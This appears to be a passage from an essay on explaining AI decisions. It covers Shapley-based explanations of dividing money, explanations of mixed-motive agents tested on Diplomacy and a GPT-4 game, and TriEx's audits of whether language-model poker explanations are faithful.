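Some evidence supports a related method of explaining how to divide money. Suppose Alice can earn $10 alone, Bob can earn $30 alone, and together they can earn $60. The Shapley value, which earlier sections used to divide a credit score among inputs, gives Alice $20 and Bob $40. To explain this, we can split the $60 into parts that are easy to judge. Each person keeps what they could earn alone, and they share the remaining $20 equally because earning it takes both of them. In *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations* (2022), Nizri, Azaria and Hazon tested explanations that break a division into simpler cases in this way. The 630 participants considered the division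 fairer with these explanations than with other explanations or none. This greater acceptance doesn't depend on hiding anything, because the explanation describes the rule that produced the division.

### Agents whose interests partly conflict

In the examples so far, one system decides for everybody. But Alice and Bob might each have an AI agent that negotiates for them. Suppose Bob's agent lets Alice get out first in return for a lower fare, because it expects her agent to refuse the ride otherwise. To judge this decision, Bob needs to know what his agent believed about Alice's agent and whether that belief was right. He also has to keep the explanation from Alice's agent, which could use it to get a better deal next time.

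Dafoe and colleagues call such interests "mixed motives", because they are partly shared and partly opposed. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, developed explanations for these situations and tested them on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. In the version they used, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. A program simulates the next turn many times and explains a move in three ways:

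- **Payoffs:** It fixes the move, simulates the other players' moves, and calculates how well each player does on average.
- **Probable moves:** It shows the move that each of the other players makes most often in these simulations.
- **Shared interests:** It runs the simulations again without fixing the move and calculates the correlation between each pair of players' payoffs. A correlation near 1 means that two players tend to gain and lose together, and one near −1 means that each gains when the other loses.

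In one example, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey to keep Italy out of Constantinople. The payoffs show that the move is hostile to Italy and friendly to Turkey, and the correlations show that Austria and Italy are already enemies.

A strong player and an intermediate one also named the friends and enemies on 30 boards. The correlations matched their judgements about as well as the players agreed with each other.

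In the first user study, 23 people who knew the rules saw three boards. Each board came with a different type of explanation and two strategies, one of which had a higher expected payoff. The table shows how often people changed their ratings in the intended direction after seeing the explanation.

| Change | Probable moves | Payoffs and shared interests | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| More willing to choose the better strategy | 57% | 65% | 65% |
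| Less willing to choose the worse strategy | 52% | 43% | 57% |
| Said they better understood the effect on friends and enemies | 23% | 36% | 41% |

All these results were statistically significant except the 23%.

The second study used a game in which three GPT-4 agents are suspected of a robbery. They send one another private messages and then declare each of the others guilty or innocent. Thirty-three computer science students judged which of two messages an agent should send. After they saw payoffs and shared interests, their answers moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%.

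These studies show that people follow the explanations, but not that they make better decisions, because the explanations included the expected payoffs that also defined the better option. The studies did not test what people do when the simulations are wrong, so we can't tell whether the explanations would cause overreliance. The second study also excluded five people who said they did not understand the explanations, which probably made the explanations look more helpful.

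The method may be hard to use outside a game. The researchers could simulate the other players because they had the programs that controlled them. Bob's agent would have to guess how Alice's agent behaves, and a bad guess would produce a wrong explanation. Orner and colleagues had a similar problem with the GPT-4 agents. They simulated only the most likely wording of each message, which sometimes led to outcomes that were improbable when the wording could vary. They left probable moves out of the second study partly for this reason.

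### Three views of a poker player

Instead of running simulations, Bob could ask his agent what it believes about Alice's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, examined such accounts in games of poker. The players were six language models from 2025 and five simple programs with fixed styles of play. TriEx records three views of each decision by a language model:

1. The model explains its action before taking it.
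2. It keeps a profile of every opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and updates the profiles after each hand.
3. Another language model audits the explanation. It compares the explanation with the action, the profiles and figures from the game software, such as the estimated chance of winning. A separate program also checks the decision against fixed rules.

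The audits classified an explanation as "rationalized" if it contained contradictions or implausible reasons, or left out beliefs that mattered. The table covers 2,427 decisions.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the language model | Rationalised, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
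| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as the situation gets more complex. This may be true, but the audits compare explanations with the state of the game, not with what the model computed. If a model overestimates its hand, bets accordingly and gives the hand's strength as its reason, the explanation is faithful, but an auditor may find it implausible. Models probably make more such mistakes in complex situations. The fixed rules also flagged every explanation of a high-risk action and only 11% of the others, so the flags seem to have depended largely on the action itself.

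A second test gives better evidence about the opponent profiles. The researchers changed one score in a profile, for example from 0.5 to 0.92, left the rest of the prompt as it was, and had the model decide again. For aggressiveness and risk tolerance, the action changed about a quarter of the time, and the changes went in the expected direction in 88% to 89% of cases. So the profiles influence what the models do, and reading them would help Bob understand his agent. But the models received the profiles as part of their input, so the test doesn't show whether they also use beliefs they haven't written down.

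The auditors were right at least 95% of the time about whether a profile overestimated or underestimated a trait. Their numerical ratings were much less reliable, and the correlation with the opponents' actual behaviour ranged from 0.12 to 0.72 depending on the auditor. Bob could therefore give more weight to an auditor's judgement that his agent overestimated how aggressive Alice's agent was than to a rating of 3 out of 5 for the profile.

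These checks were possible because the software recorded every player's actions over many hands and because five of the opponents had known styles. After a single negotiation over a taxi, an auditor would have far less evidence of what Alice's agent is like, and Alice would have good reason not to provide more.
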